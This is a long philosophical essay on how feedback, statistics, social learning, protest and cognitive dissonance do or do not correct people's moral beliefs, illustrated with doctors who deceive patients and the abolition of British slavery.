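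The doctors who do see the harm may overreact. With a learning rate of 0.2, a doctor who values the lie at +1 lowers that value to −19.2 after one outcome of −100. Her lucky colleague still values it at +1. Neither value is close to the true average, and the two doctors differ only in what happened to their patients.

A vivid disaster could also turn someone against the better option. If a doctor gives her first frank prognosis and the patient then attempts suicide, the doctor may never give another. Hogarth and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. People avoid what has hurt them, so they never get the experience that might change their minds.

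### Scattering

Credit assignment is hard when one person has to work out which of her own acts caused an outcome, and much harder when thousands of people each contribute a little to the same harm.

Suppose that 10,000 doctors prescribe unnecessary antibiotics to please their patients, and that the resulting resistant infections kill 100 people a year in total. On average, each doctor is responsible for 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.4 over a forty-year career. If one doctor stops, the expected number of deaths a year falls from 100 to 99.99. But if the deaths are independent, chance alone will typically move the yearly total about 10 away from its average, a thousand times the effect of her stopping. She would need about a million years of records for the chance variation in the average to shrink to the size of that effect.

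Resistant bacteria also spread, so a careful doctor may see as many resistant infections as a careless one. If so, by the earlier test, the infections are not a reliable sign to a doctor that she is prescribing badly. She does, however, see that patients are satisfied when they leave with a prescription.

If all 10,000 doctors stopped writing these prescriptions, the fall in deaths might be obvious within a few years. A health service can therefore detect an effect in its records that none of its doctors could detect in her own patients. A doctor who sees no effect in her own patients would be wrong to conclude that her prescriptions make no difference.

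### Absence

Some harms never produce a signal that reaches the people responsible. The reasons differ between animals, distant strangers and future people.

Animals can show distress, but often the only people who see it have a reason to ignore it. A hen in a crowded shed may pull out her own feathers. The people who buy her eggs don't see this, and the farmer, who does, would lose money by giving her more room. The hen can't explain what is wrong or dispute someone else's account of it. People have to interpret her behaviour, and those who know hens best may also profit from them.

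A stranger harmed far away could explain what is wrong if she knew whom to tell. A woman whose lungs are damaged by dust in a textile factory doesn't know who bought the shirts, and the buyers know only that the shirts were cheap. Failures to help produce even less feedback. Someone who ignores a famine appeal hears nothing from the people his money would have saved. He would also hear nothing if the appeal were a fraud, so he can't learn from the silence whether his money would have saved anyone.

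Future people cannot give feedback to the people whose decisions affect them, because effects don't come before their causes. If a government buries toxic waste in containers that will last two hundred years, the officials who approved the plan will never meet anyone who drinks the contaminated water. Officials can predict the harm, but they can't get better at such predictions by making them repeatedly and seeing how they turn out.

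Hogarth and colleagues observe that people often assume that what they have seen matches what they are trying to judge. They add that it is unclear how even an ideal reasoner should correct for observations she never made. A doctor may know that patients who died can't complain about their treatment, and still not know how many of them would have.

### When feedback rewards the mistake

Feedback can be immediate, frequent and clear, and still make matters worse. In Greene's example, a rat's favourite food contains a slow, fatal poison that the rat can't detect. If each meal had made the rat sick a few hours later, it would have learned to avoid the food.

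Under the simple learning rule, if each meal brings 8 units of pleasure, the value that the rat attaches to the food approaches 8 and its prediction error approaches zero. The rat comes to predict almost perfectly how much it will enjoy the next meal, but the only event that would reveal that it has overvalued the food also ends its learning.

A person who harms others can be in the rat's position. Suppose a landlord evicts tenants the first time they are late with the rent. The remaining tenants are frightened and pay promptly, so every eviction seems to work. He never sees the evicted family that had to split up and sleep on different relatives' sofas. He learns from experience how to collect rent, but nothing he sees gives him a reason to reconsider what he is doing to his tenants.

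The poison would also kill a model-based rat if the rat's model left out the poison, but Greene thinks such a rat is closer to a solution. If it could understand English, someone could tell it that the food would eventually kill it, and it could add this to its model. A model-free rat would need to feel sick to learn to avoid the food. People can learn in both ways, so the landlord could change his mind after reading a report on what happens to evicted families, though somebody would first have to follow those families and write the report.

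### Ignorance of the long run

No report could cover all the consequences of an act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost nothing about the total consequences of what they do, and that consequentialism therefore cannot guide them.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarize his argument. Acts that affect which people will exist normally have vast effects that nobody can trace, and so do acts that help cause such acts. Many of the most morally important acts clearly affect who will exist, and a great many seemingly trivial acts help cause others that do. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of their total consequences.

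If the doctor's consultation overruns by ten minutes, for example, a nurse may get home late, conceive at a different moment and so have a different child. That child may have thousands of descendants, each of whom will affect other people. In Lenman's own example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Kahneman and Klein make a related point about prediction. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

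Lenman was concerned with how people should choose, but his argument also implies a limit on what they can learn, because practice can't improve a judgment whose results nobody ever sees. Nobody in the bandit's lifetime could have discovered where sparing the woman would lead, and even now nobody can compare the actual history of Europe with what would have happened if he had killed her.

Some effects fade with time, such as the ten minutes the nurse lost that evening. But once a different child is born, the difference may grow with each generation.

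Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues instead that unforeseeable consequences need not affect the decision in what she calls simple cases. Someone deciding whether to help an old woman across the road can imagine that helping will somehow cause a disaster in three hundred years, but can just as easily imagine that not helping will. With no reason to think either outcome more likely, they can give both equal probabilities. The two possibilities then cancel out, and the person can decide based on the foreseeable benefit to the old woman.

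This lets her decide whether to help, but it doesn't make the outcome informative. If helping has a visible benefit of 1 and an unseen effect that is equally likely to be +1,000,000 or −1,000,000, its expected value is +1, so she should help. But the actual total will be either 1,000,001 or −999,999. Even someone who could see that total would learn almost nothing from it about whether helping people across roads is a good policy.

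In what Greaves calls complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, preventing children from dying of malaria may change how fast a population grows, which could be good or bad for later generations in several ways. These effects don't cancel out neatly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

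Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses statistical theory to argue that Lenman is too pessimistic. On this view, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can favour strategies based on them. This is sensible for consequences that people can sample. For those that nobody will ever observe, it still assumes that they aren't systematically better under the opposite strategy.

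A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that unseen high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgments about expected value. It adds that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. This is a good defence of consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right. The reply also accepts that an act could be right or wrong because of consequences that nobody will ever learn from.

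Greaves points out that the difficulty also affects any other moral theory that gives consequences some weight, which includes most theories on which people have a duty to help others.

### Catastrophes nobody notices

If harms can stay hidden from the people who cause them, a whole society might be doing something terrible without realising it. Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that ours probably is.

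He gives two arguments. The first is inductive. Most other societies, past and present, have been guilty of serious wrongdoing that they didn't recognise, so ours probably is too. The second is that our practices could be horribly wrong in many ways. Even if each seems unlikely, we are much less likely to have avoided all of them than to have avoided any one.

To illustrate the second argument, suppose there are ten possible catastrophes, each with a 10% chance of being real. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten depended on a single disputed question, such as whether a certain kind of being can suffer, the probability could be as low as 10%.

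A freer press and more science give us some reason to hope that our society is better than earlier ones at finding its mistakes, as a critic of the inductive argument could point out. But a free press helps most when the victims or their allies can speak to reporters, and science can measure a harm only after someone has thought to look for it. Neither helps us much in learning how our actions will affect people three hundred years from now.

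The inductive argument also relies on moral knowledge, because we can say that past societies committed wrongs they did not recognise only if we can recognise those wrongs now. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore accept that people can sometimes correct such mistakes, perhaps centuries later, when it is too late to help the victims.

Williams concludes that a society should urgently look for its moral mistakes. He also recommends saving resources and staying flexible, so that people can change course quickly when they discover one. People can follow this advice without knowing which practice is the catastrophe, but they need ways to look for harms that would otherwise go unnoticed.

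### Records, statistics and follow-up

People can learn about the consequences of their choices sooner by collecting information about outcomes they would not otherwise see. A hospital could call patients' families six months after each death and ask whether the patient had made a will, seen the people he wanted to see, or received treatment he would have refused if he had known the odds. This would reduce the delay and reach families who never thought to complain.

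Pooling the answers would help detect rare harms. Suppose 40 doctors each mislead 50 patients, and 2% of these 2,000 patients suffer some serious harm, compared with 0.5% of 2,000 similar patients who hear the truth. Each doctor would see only one case on average among the patients she misled, but the hospital would expect about 40 cases among all the misled patients and 10 among the others. This difference of 30 is more than four times the typical chance fluctuation of about 7.

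Statistical methods often detect weak patterns of this kind better than professionals do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the formulas' advantage comes from finding weak cues and using them consistently.

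The results may not change how anyone feels. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. Similarly, a doctor who had read the hospital's figures might still feel that *this* patient would be better off not knowing, so the hospital might need to change its policies without waiting for her intuitions to change.

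Hogarth and colleagues suggest making an environment kind by simulating experience. In their studies, people who watched a long series of outcomes from a random process made quite accurate judgments about problems that others usually get wrong. A trainee doctor could similarly work through 500 simulated patients in a week and see what happened to each one months after the conversation. She could learn only the patterns the designers put into the simulation, so the designers would need good records first.

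Where no records exist, a group can try to imagine the harm before acting. In Klein's premortem method, team members suppose that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Officials planning a waste site could do this as if they were someone drinking the water in three hundred years. The exercise would give them possible harms to investigate, but no evidence that any of them was real.

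All these methods require someone to decide what to count. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs a reliable and measurable criterion. If the hospital chose patient satisfaction as its criterion, better statistics would only help its doctors please patients, just as a more precise sense of taste would help Greene's rat find the poisoned food.

### Feedback for ethics consultants

Hospitals employ clinical ethics consultants to give moral advice when patients, families and staff are uncertain or in conflict, for example about who should decide for an unconscious patient. Watson and Guidry-Grimes, in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, argue that these consultants can become moral experts, meaning that they can help others make better moral decisions. But they think the consultants work in a wicked environment.

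They contrast a surgeon, who can usually tell whether she has fixed the problem, with a policymaker, who rarely knows whether a policy worked, because too much else affects the result. Ethics consultation is more like policymaking. The surgeon's aim is settled before she starts, while the consultant partly advises on what the aim should be. If a consultant recommends ending treatment and the patient dies peacefully, the death alone doesn't show whether the advice was good.

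Watson and Guidry-Grimes say that useful feedback on a consultant should meet four demands:

1. It should come from people who are well placed to judge, and at the right time.
2. It should minimise partiality and bias in who responds.
3. It should be regular enough to include a wide variety of cases.
4. It should cover all the skills and knowledge that a consultant needs.

They warn against relying on satisfaction reports and occasional praise, and note that a standard hospital measure, such as how long patients stay, can mislead. The thanks our doctor receives would fail at least the first two demands, because patients thank her before they know the truth, and the ones she harms most may not live to respond. A review six months later by a bereaved family and an outside doctor would do better on both.

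Watson and Guidry-Grimes propose such feedback but don't report a trial showing that it improves anyone's advice. They also admit that a wicked environment makes it hard to know whether any feedback tracks expertise. A reviewer who shares a consultant's mistaken values would praise her mistakes.

They do offer some evidence that consultants' advice isn't arbitrary. Of four ethicists in their department, one is a Kantian, one is a pragmatist, one is a particularist, who doubts that general principles can settle particular cases, and one refuses to commit to any approach. Yet the four agree about what matters and what to recommend in the vast majority of consultations. This is stronger evidence than agreement among followers of a single theory, and the four also trained in very different places. But they now work in the same hospital, under similar laws and professional codes, and might agree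 because they have all learned what those codes require.

### Rules as stored experience

A moral rule can carry lessons from far more cases than one person could ever see. Greene thinks culture passes on lessons in a similar way to instinct. An animal born with a fear of a predator benefits from its ancestors' trial and error and from the failures of animals that left no descendants. It doesn't have to learn about the predator from its own experience, which would be dangerous.

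The harms of deceiving patients may come too late or too rarely for a young doctor to discover them. But over several generations, her profession might have seen enough broken trust and wasted final months to make honesty its rule. If so, she would do better to follow the rule than to trust her first fifty cases, because her own good results from lying would be weak evidence against it.

However, a rule can survive without being good. Greene argues that evolution favoured cooperation within groups because it helped them outcompete other groups, and that it didn't favour cooperation with everyone. A rule of stealing neighbours' cattle might feed a tribe's children for centuries and spread as the tribe grows. The rule would reflect a great deal of the tribe's experience and almost none of its neighbours'.

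A good rule can also become outdated. If medicine could once do nothing for cancer, a doctor who hid the diagnosis might not have taken many treatment choices away from her patient. Once treatments exist that he could reasonably accept or refuse, hiding it takes away much more. A doctor may inherit the rule without learning why people adopted it, and then she can't easily tell whether the reason still applies.

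A moral rule's consequences are harder to discover when everyone obeys it, because their obedience produces no evidence about the alternatives. If every doctor in a country conceals bad prognoses, its hospitals can keep excellent records for fifty years and still have no cases in which a doctor told the patient the truth. To make a comparison, they would have to look at a country with a different rule or allow some of their own doctors to break the rule.

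## Correction by other people and by social conflict

People can object to a rule before anyone has records of what happens without it, and their objections sometimes persuade a person whose own experience has not shown him that the rule is wrong. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, captained slave ships in the mid-eighteenth century. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as a deeply religious man who tortured and killed captives without moral scruples. He came to look back on this with horror only decades after his last voyage, once a campaign against the trade had begun.

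Hidden consequences can't explain Newton's clear conscience. The suffering was immediate and constant, a few feet below the deck he stood on. The captives also made their objections plain, sometimes by revolting, but he apparently didn't think their objections counted.

### Complaint, blame and punishment

When a patient turns cold, his doctor has to guess why. Suppose the man who read his scan report instead tells her that she said the next round of treatment might cure him, and that he would have spent the month at home if he had known the truth. This largely solves her credit assignment problem, because he has identified the act he objects to. He has also described a loss she could not see, and he has made a claim about what she owed him, which she could not have got from a scan or a missed visit. She can ask whether the claim holds for other patients, whether she would make it herself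 in his position, and whether she has a good answer to it.

The claim may still be wrong. Another patient may complain just as sincerely that an honest doctor took away his hope. Both men are angry, so she will learn more from comparing their reasons than from counting their complaints.

Blame and punishment give the doctor a reason to change even if the complaint doesn't persuade her. But a formal reprimand, like the man's coldness, could teach her only to avoid being found out.

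Blame can also make people more defiant. In the 2016 American presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters "deplorables". Practical Ethics (2019), summarising a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, reports that people on the right treated the label as a badge of honour. Anderson is more hopeful about sincere testimony of personal experience, and cites changing attitudes to gay marriage as a sign that it can change minds. Those attitudes changed for several reasons, so the example illustrates her claim but doesn't prove it.

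Even when people take blame to heart, it can mislead them if the standards behind it are wrong. Suppose a nurse answers a dying patient's questions truthfully against a senior doctor's wishes, and her colleagues treat her as disloyal. If they blame nurses for 40% of such disclosures but only 5% of comforting lies, and the lies are wrong, then blame would follow the right act eight times as often as the wrong one, and a nurse who learned from it would act worse.

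### Learning from what others do

People also learn from others who never criticise them. In six studies reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) described various behaviours as common or uncommon to a total of 2,671 participants. Participants changed both their beliefs about what other people approve of and their own moral beliefs.

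A person might go along with others through decision biasing or value shaping. In decision biasing, what others do affects her choice without changing how much she values the options. In value shaping, an option becomes more valuable to her because others choose it. Suppose the doctor values a comforting lie at 5 and joins a ward where everyone tells such lies. Under decision biasing, she lies more often there, but the value stays at 5, and her old habits return when she leaves. Under value shaping, each colleague's example works like a reward. If the reward is 10 and her learning rate is 0.2, the value rises to 6 after one example and 6.8 after two, and she keeps the higher value when she changes jobs.

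In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman (2025) compared computational models of decision biasing and value shaping. They tested whether people facing moral dilemmas changed their strategies after learning about others' judgments. Decision biasing did not adequately explain the results, while value shaping better explained why the changes persisted. Calcott and Cushman conclude that social norms may shape the strategies people use to make moral choices as well as the choices themselves. The work is a one-page abstract that reports no sample size or effect sizes, so the strength of this influence is hard to judge.

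Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how deep such changes go. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) had 68 people make moral decisions before and after observing a peer who was either considerate or antisocial. The participants' own preferences came to resemble the peer's.

In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) found a shallower effect with a cheating game. Participants in a brain scanner saw a die roll and chose which of two dice to report, knowing that the false one always paid €2 to €8 more. After 50 choices, they alternated between choosing again and predicting whether members of a group had cheated. A computer simulated two groups, one mostly honest and the other mostly dishonest. The 31 people analysed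 cheated in 55.3% of choices at first and 69.6% alongside the dishonest group. Alongside the honest group they cheated in 60%, not significantly different from the starting rate.

The dishonest group therefore made people behave worse, but the honest group did not improve their behavior. In the best-fitting model, a person weighs the extra money against her moral discomfort at cheating. Learning how often others cheat makes cheating more attractive to her without changing her underlying preferences about money and honesty. This is closer to decision biasing than to value shaping. The sample was small and the task concerned only cheating for money, so the study does not refute Calcott and Cushman, whose participants faced moral dilemmas.

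Other people's influence, whether deep or shallow, is evidence about right and wrong only if those people have some independent way of telling right from wrong. Suppose each of ten colleagues is twice as likely to approve of a practice if it is right as if it is wrong. Ten independent approvals multiply the odds that it is right by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the colleagues copied the tenth, the odds only double. A newcomer who sees all ten approve may not know whether they judged independently.

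Copying can also mislead. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues note in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* that conformity helps when people observe others who face the same task and harms when the tasks differ. For example, emergency surgeons must decide in minutes and often cannot consult the patient, so a young hospice doctor who copies their manner could learn to consult patients far too little.

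### Can private reasoning correct the group?

Someone who has absorbed a bad norm might still realize, by thinking about it, that it makes no sense. Haidt, who devised the story of Mark and Julie, doubts that this happens often. He thinks the ordinary person reasons like a lawyer, looking for arguments to support a judgment already reached by intuition, and rarely like an impartial judge. His evidence includes experiments in which such stories left people morally dumbfounded. He is more hopeful about conversation, where another person can prompt an intuition that someone would not have had alone.

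Hindriks's *How Does Reasoning (Fail to) Contribute to Moral Judgment* (2015) replies that the experiments do not show people reasoning badly. Someone may think that the rule against incest has no exceptions, even where nobody gets hurt. If so, "you're not supposed to" is a reason, and she can keep her verdict even if she has no other reason for it.

Hindriks also objects that Haidt studied only how people judge strangers. When people consider their own conduct, reasoning often changes what they believe. For example, a driver feels uneasy about speeding, then notices that everyone else is speeding too and decides that it is fine. The psychologist Albert Bandura calls this moral disengagement, which means persuading oneself that a moral standard doesn't apply to something one wants to do. People also do this by blaming the victim, using mild words for brutal acts and describing people as animals.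 In interviews, American prison staff who carried out executions described managing their thoughts to go through with the killing. Other studies link disengagement to cheating, lying and stealing.

This is a good reply to the claim that private reasoning has no effect, but it is discouraging, because the driver's first reaction was better than his conclusion. Hindriks recognises this and looks for evidence that reasoning can also be impartial. He finds it in people who see being moral as central to who they are. They disengage less and tend to be kinder to people outside their own group. However, these findings are correlations, and people might come to see themselves as moral because they rarely make excuses.

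Hindriks adds the demanding condition that a person's standards must be adequate to begin with. A slaveholder with a strong sense of duty might apply his standards impartially and never ask whether he should own anyone. Reflection may not help him either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports research in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If a norm is bad, this kind of reflection might only lead someone to follow it more faithfully.

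### Anderson on power and protest

Elizabeth Anderson of the University of Michigan argues that this problem is worst where some people have power over others. The powerful can easily confuse their own interests with what is right, and they often do not have to listen to the people who would correct them. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes her view of what people owe each other as broadly contractualist, meaning it concerns principles people could justify to one another.

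Punishing people who complain can make moral feedback uninformative. Suppose complaints follow 20% of a landowner's wrong acts and 2% of his right ones, so a complaint multiplies the odds that he did wrong by ten. The complaints about his right acts come from rich neighbours he can't evict. He then starts to evict anyone else who complains, and nine in ten of the people who would have complained about his wrong acts keep quiet. Complaints now follow 2% of his wrong acts and 2% of his right ones, so a complaint is no longer evidence that he did wrong, although he may sincerely believe that he is listening to everyone who objects.

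Anderson (2015) argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* that philosophers' usual methods did little to correct American defenders of slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God. Slaveholders could accept both principles and dispute how they applied. For example, a slaveholder who imagined himself enslaved might decide he would want a kind master. Testing principles against intuitions about cases did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many of them shared their opponents' racist and authoritarian assumptions.

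Anderson thinks people needed to use contentious politics, her term for collective action that disrupts normal life, and to include the oppressed in moral argument as people who make their own claims. A slaveholder who debates slavery with another white man can treat it as a question about third parties, but when a woman who has escaped from slavery tells him he has no right to own her, he has to answer her or openly refuse.

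Protest can also be ordinary evidence against factual claims. If a planter says that the people he enslaves are contented, a revolt counts against his claim. If he says that they can't reason or govern themselves, they can refute him by organising a movement and arguing well. Much of the moral defence of slavery rested on these claims.

Argument could sometimes have an effect, since Anderson herself discusses a slaveholder named Brisbane whose confidence an argument shook. Protest can also be wrong, because movements can be reactionary, and their success depends partly on power, as with the unrest that Railton describes. Anderson's evidence therefore supports the modest claim that excluding the people affected removes an important source of correction. It gives less support to the claim that only their protest can change moral beliefs, because societies have also passed laws to protect animals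 and small children, who cannot organise.

### What protest changed in Britain

For most of the eighteenth century, few people in Britain publicly questioned the slave trade. Its defenders said that the Bible permitted slavery, that captives were better off than they would have been in Africa, and that British prosperity depended on the colonies.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown uses the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath to explain why an organised campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s. Conditions on the slave ships had been dreadful for generations, so they cannot by themselves explain why the campaign began then.

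The movement then grew quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a country full of pamphlets, poems, sermons and images about the ships and plantations. Local groups sent petitions to Parliament, and people from different churches and classes stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved workers. Olaudah Equiano, who had himself been enslaved, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. A woman buying sugar in Bristol would never have seen the suffering of the people who cut the cane, but campaigners told her about it and about its connection to her own purchases.

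A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the movement. It revived in the early nineteenth century, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Enslaved people kept resisting, and at the end of 1831 tens of thousands in Jamaica refused to work without wages. The protest became an uprising, which the colonial authorities crushed with mass executions. Less than two years later, Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

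These events fit Anderson's account, but another explanation is possible. Britain was industrialising, and political influence was growing among manufacturers and their workers, many of whom had little to lose from abolition. The people with most to lose changed their minds least, and the government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The campaign therefore seems to have worked mainly by persuading bystanders, who were then strong enough to overrule the planters. Both explanations predict this, and it is hard to distinguish between them using a single country's history.

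### What emancipation showed

Planters had predicted that freed people would massacre their former owners, refuse to work and ruin the colonies. The law took effect on 1 August 1834, but most freed people first became "apprentices", who still had to work for their former owners without pay for most of the week. They protested, and magistrates sent many of them, including women, to workhouses with treadmills. Britain ended apprenticeship early, in 1838, and no massacre took place.

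The economic results were mixed. In Jamaica, where land was available, many people left the plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar production fell steeply. In Antigua and Barbados, which had little spare land, most kept working on the estates and production held up. The prediction that freed people would be idle was wrong, since the Jamaicans who left the plantations were still working. Abolitionists who had promised that free workers would produce more sugar than enslaved ones were also wrong about Jamaica.

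Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines how people judged the success of emancipation in societies that had ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Their judgments depended on what they thought emancipation was testing. A planter could measure success in tons of sugar, while freed people wanted to choose their employers and hours and to have time for their families. By disputing the terms of their work, freed people changed what others understood freedom to be. Anderson argues that a society is more likely to correct its biases when everyone affected by a social experiment like emancipation can help to design it and interpret its results.

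The same question of what to measure came up in the imaginary trial of deceived patients. Several predictions that people had used to defend slavery clearly proved false after emancipation. It is a further question whether emancipation is also evidence that slavery would have been wrong even if those predictions had come true.

### Testing ways of life by living them

The idea that people can test values by acting on them goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defended "experiments of living". Mill thought nobody could know in advance which ways of life would suit which people, so society should let them try different ones.

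Mill's own life provides an example. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and trained him to analyse everything. At 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months, and reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Mill still thought happiness was the ultimate end, but he concluded that people reach it by aiming at other things, and that feeling needs cultivating as much as analysis does. His depression could have had many causes, but it gave him a reason to doubt a theory of the good life that he had accepted since childhood.

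The American pragmatist John Dewey applied a similar idea to moral principles in general, which he thought people should treat as hypotheses. Someone facing a problem proposes a way to act, tries it, and sees whether it resolves the problem and whether she can accept the results, including those she didn't expect. Anderson develops this approach in her work on emancipation, adding that the people affected should help judge the results.

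*Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) distinguishes experiments in living, which mostly test what suits a person, from moral experiments, which test whether an act is wrong. In one example, Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unflattering dress. The friend usually lies, but this time he tells the truth, and Alice is slightly hurt, thanks him and changes her outfit. Although he had predicted her reaction exactly, he finds that he doesn't feel he has wronged her, and he becomes less confident that honesty in such cases is wrong.

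He observes his own moral intuition, which Popper and Hänni treat as messy and possibly biased data. They accept that ten experiments with the same flaw are worth much less than ten with independent flaws. If the friend has learned to feel comfortable whenever people thank him, he will get the same answer every time he repeats the experiment.

### The price of an informative experiment

Mill would let society forbid an experiment that violated a definite obligation to someone else. But many moral questions are about such obligations, and Popper and Hänni describe a problem with testing them. An experimenter can learn a lot about whether an act is wrong only if she thinks there is a real chance that it is. If the experiment consists of doing the act, she takes the same chance of doing something wrong.

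Information theory can measure this. If *p* is her probability that the act is wrong, the most she can expect to learn by finding out, in bits, is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A moral experiment with a 1% chance of being wrong provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. This rises to 0.47 bits at a 10% chance and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%.

*When knowing right means doing wrong*, an informal essay, compares learning right from wrong to throwing darts blindfolded at a board of unknown shape. Nobody can find the board's edge without sometimes missing. Someone who only wants to avoid misses will keep throwing at the first spot that works. Two such people may settle on different spots, and each will then have a moral code that forbids what the other does.

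Popper and Hänni argue that the moral loss from an experiment is often worth accepting because the experimenter can use what she learns for the rest of her life. They imagine someone who is evenly divided about whether to become vegan and can take a class in butchering a chicken. Leading the wrong kind of life would reduce moral value by 1,000,000 units, and taking the class would reduce it by 100. If the class reveals the truth, it removes her 50% chance of choosing wrongly, for an expected net gain of 499,900 units.

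The value of the class depends on how reliably the feeling it produces points to the right answer. If it does so only 60% of the time, the gain falls to 99,900. Many people feel revulsion when they first see surgery, so she might feel it whether or not eating animals is wrong. In that case she gains nothing and loses 100. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the chicken. More generally, the experimenter gets the knowledge while someone else may suffer the wrong, and a person who believes in rights will not accept that the experimenter's later improvement justifies it. That person might object for the same reason to Popper and Hänni's proposal to punish moral pioneers lightly. Lighter punishment would also weaken one of the signals from which pioneers could learn that they had gone too far.

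The objection is weaker when every available choice might be wrong. Suppose the doctor thinks that exactly one of candour and lying is wrong, with a 30% chance that it is candour and a 70% chance that it is lying. If she is candid with 100 patients, the expected number she wrongs is 30. If she lies to ten of them and is candid with the rest, it is 34. Experimenting therefore adds four expected wrongs to the 30 she would expect without it.

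### Observing others, small trials and consent

People can sometimes learn from experiments that others have already made. American abolitionists toured Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica in 1837 to see the effects of emancipation, and their tour wronged nobody. People in a country where doctors conceal bad prognoses could study a country where doctors disclose them. But the two countries will differ in other ways, and no one can learn this way about a practice that hasn't been tried.

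Imagination is another substitute, though an imperfect one. Popper and Hänni cite two small studies in which people chose the option that saved the greater number more often in virtual reality, or when they believed they were deciding which mice would get a shock, than in written dilemmas. They add that a person can stop thinking about an imaginary trolley without anyone dying, so she has less reason to get the answer right. A perfect simulation would remove this difference, but if it contained conscious beings, experimenting on them would raise the original problem again.

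Small trials limit the damage. If there is a 50% chance that lying to patients is wrong, the expected number of patients wronged is 10 in a trial of 20 and 1,000 in a trial of 2,000, though each patient faces the same chance of being wronged. A small trial, like a single doctor, is also likely to miss a rare harm. Some practices can't be tested on a small scale. For example, a few honest doctors may not restore patients' trust in a profession that usually lies.

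Consent is the strongest answer to the objection, since people who freely agree to a risk usually have much less to complain about. It works well for many of Mill's experiments, such as a commune whose adult members share their property and can leave. It doesn't help with people who can't consent, and people with little power may agree because they are afraid to refuse.

Asking for consent can also change the act being tested. A hospital could ask patients on admission how much they want to know, and a doctor could then withhold a prognosis from a patient who had asked her to. If he and his family were later glad, she would learn something about withholding bad news with permission, but much less about lying to patients without it, because the lack of permission may be what makes the lie wrong.

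## What cognitive dissonance does to moral beliefs

Someone who does wrong may feel uneasy even if nobody objects. If the doctor thinks of herself as honest, lying to a patient may bother her within hours, even if the patient doesn't live long enough to complain. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this kind of discomfort cognitive dissonance. People feel it when their beliefs, values or acts conflict, and in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) he argued that it drives them to reduce the conflict, much as hunger drives them to eat. But the doctor can get rid of her discomfort in several ways, and most of them would leave her still lying to patients.

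### What conflicts, and how strongly

Kaaronen (2018), in *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, sets out Festinger's original definitions, in which "elements of cognition" can conflict with each other. These elements include whatever a person knows about herself, her behaviour and her surroundings.

The conflict is psychological and need not involve a logical contradiction. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, describe a man who privately believes one thing and publicly says the opposite. He can do both without contradiction, but people normally say what they believe, so what he knows he thinks doesn't fit with what he knows he said. Similarly, the doctor can believe that lying to patients is wrong and know that she lied to one this morning. A colleague who regards kind lies as part of good care could tell the same lie and feel no conflict.

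Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total amount of dissonance as a function of a simple ratio:

D / (D + C)

D is the total importance of everything that conflicts with a particular piece of knowledge, and C is the total importance of everything that fits with it, including rewards, threats and other reasons for having acted that way. Suppose the doctor's knowledge that she lied conflicts with her belief in honesty (importance 5) and her memory of the man who read his scan report (importance 1), but fits with her patient's relief (importance 2). The ratio D/(D + C) is 6/8, or 0.75. If the head of her department then tells all the doctors to keep patients hopeful, and this adds 4 to C, the ratio falls to 6/12, or 0.5. She would then feel better about telling the same lie to the same patient.

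### Ways to reduce the discomfort

Festinger thought the simplest way to reduce dissonance was often to change one's behaviour. A smoker who knows that smoking is unhealthy can quit, and the doctor can start telling her patients the truth. If her lies are wrong, this corrects the mistake for future patients. She could also tell the truth to the patients she lied to who are still alive.

She could instead change her moral belief by deciding that honesty matters less than she had thought. If she was right about honesty, her unease has made her moral beliefs worse. Such a change can also be an improvement. A nurse who grew up thinking that pain is a punishment people ought to bear might feel uneasy about giving morphine and then drop the belief.

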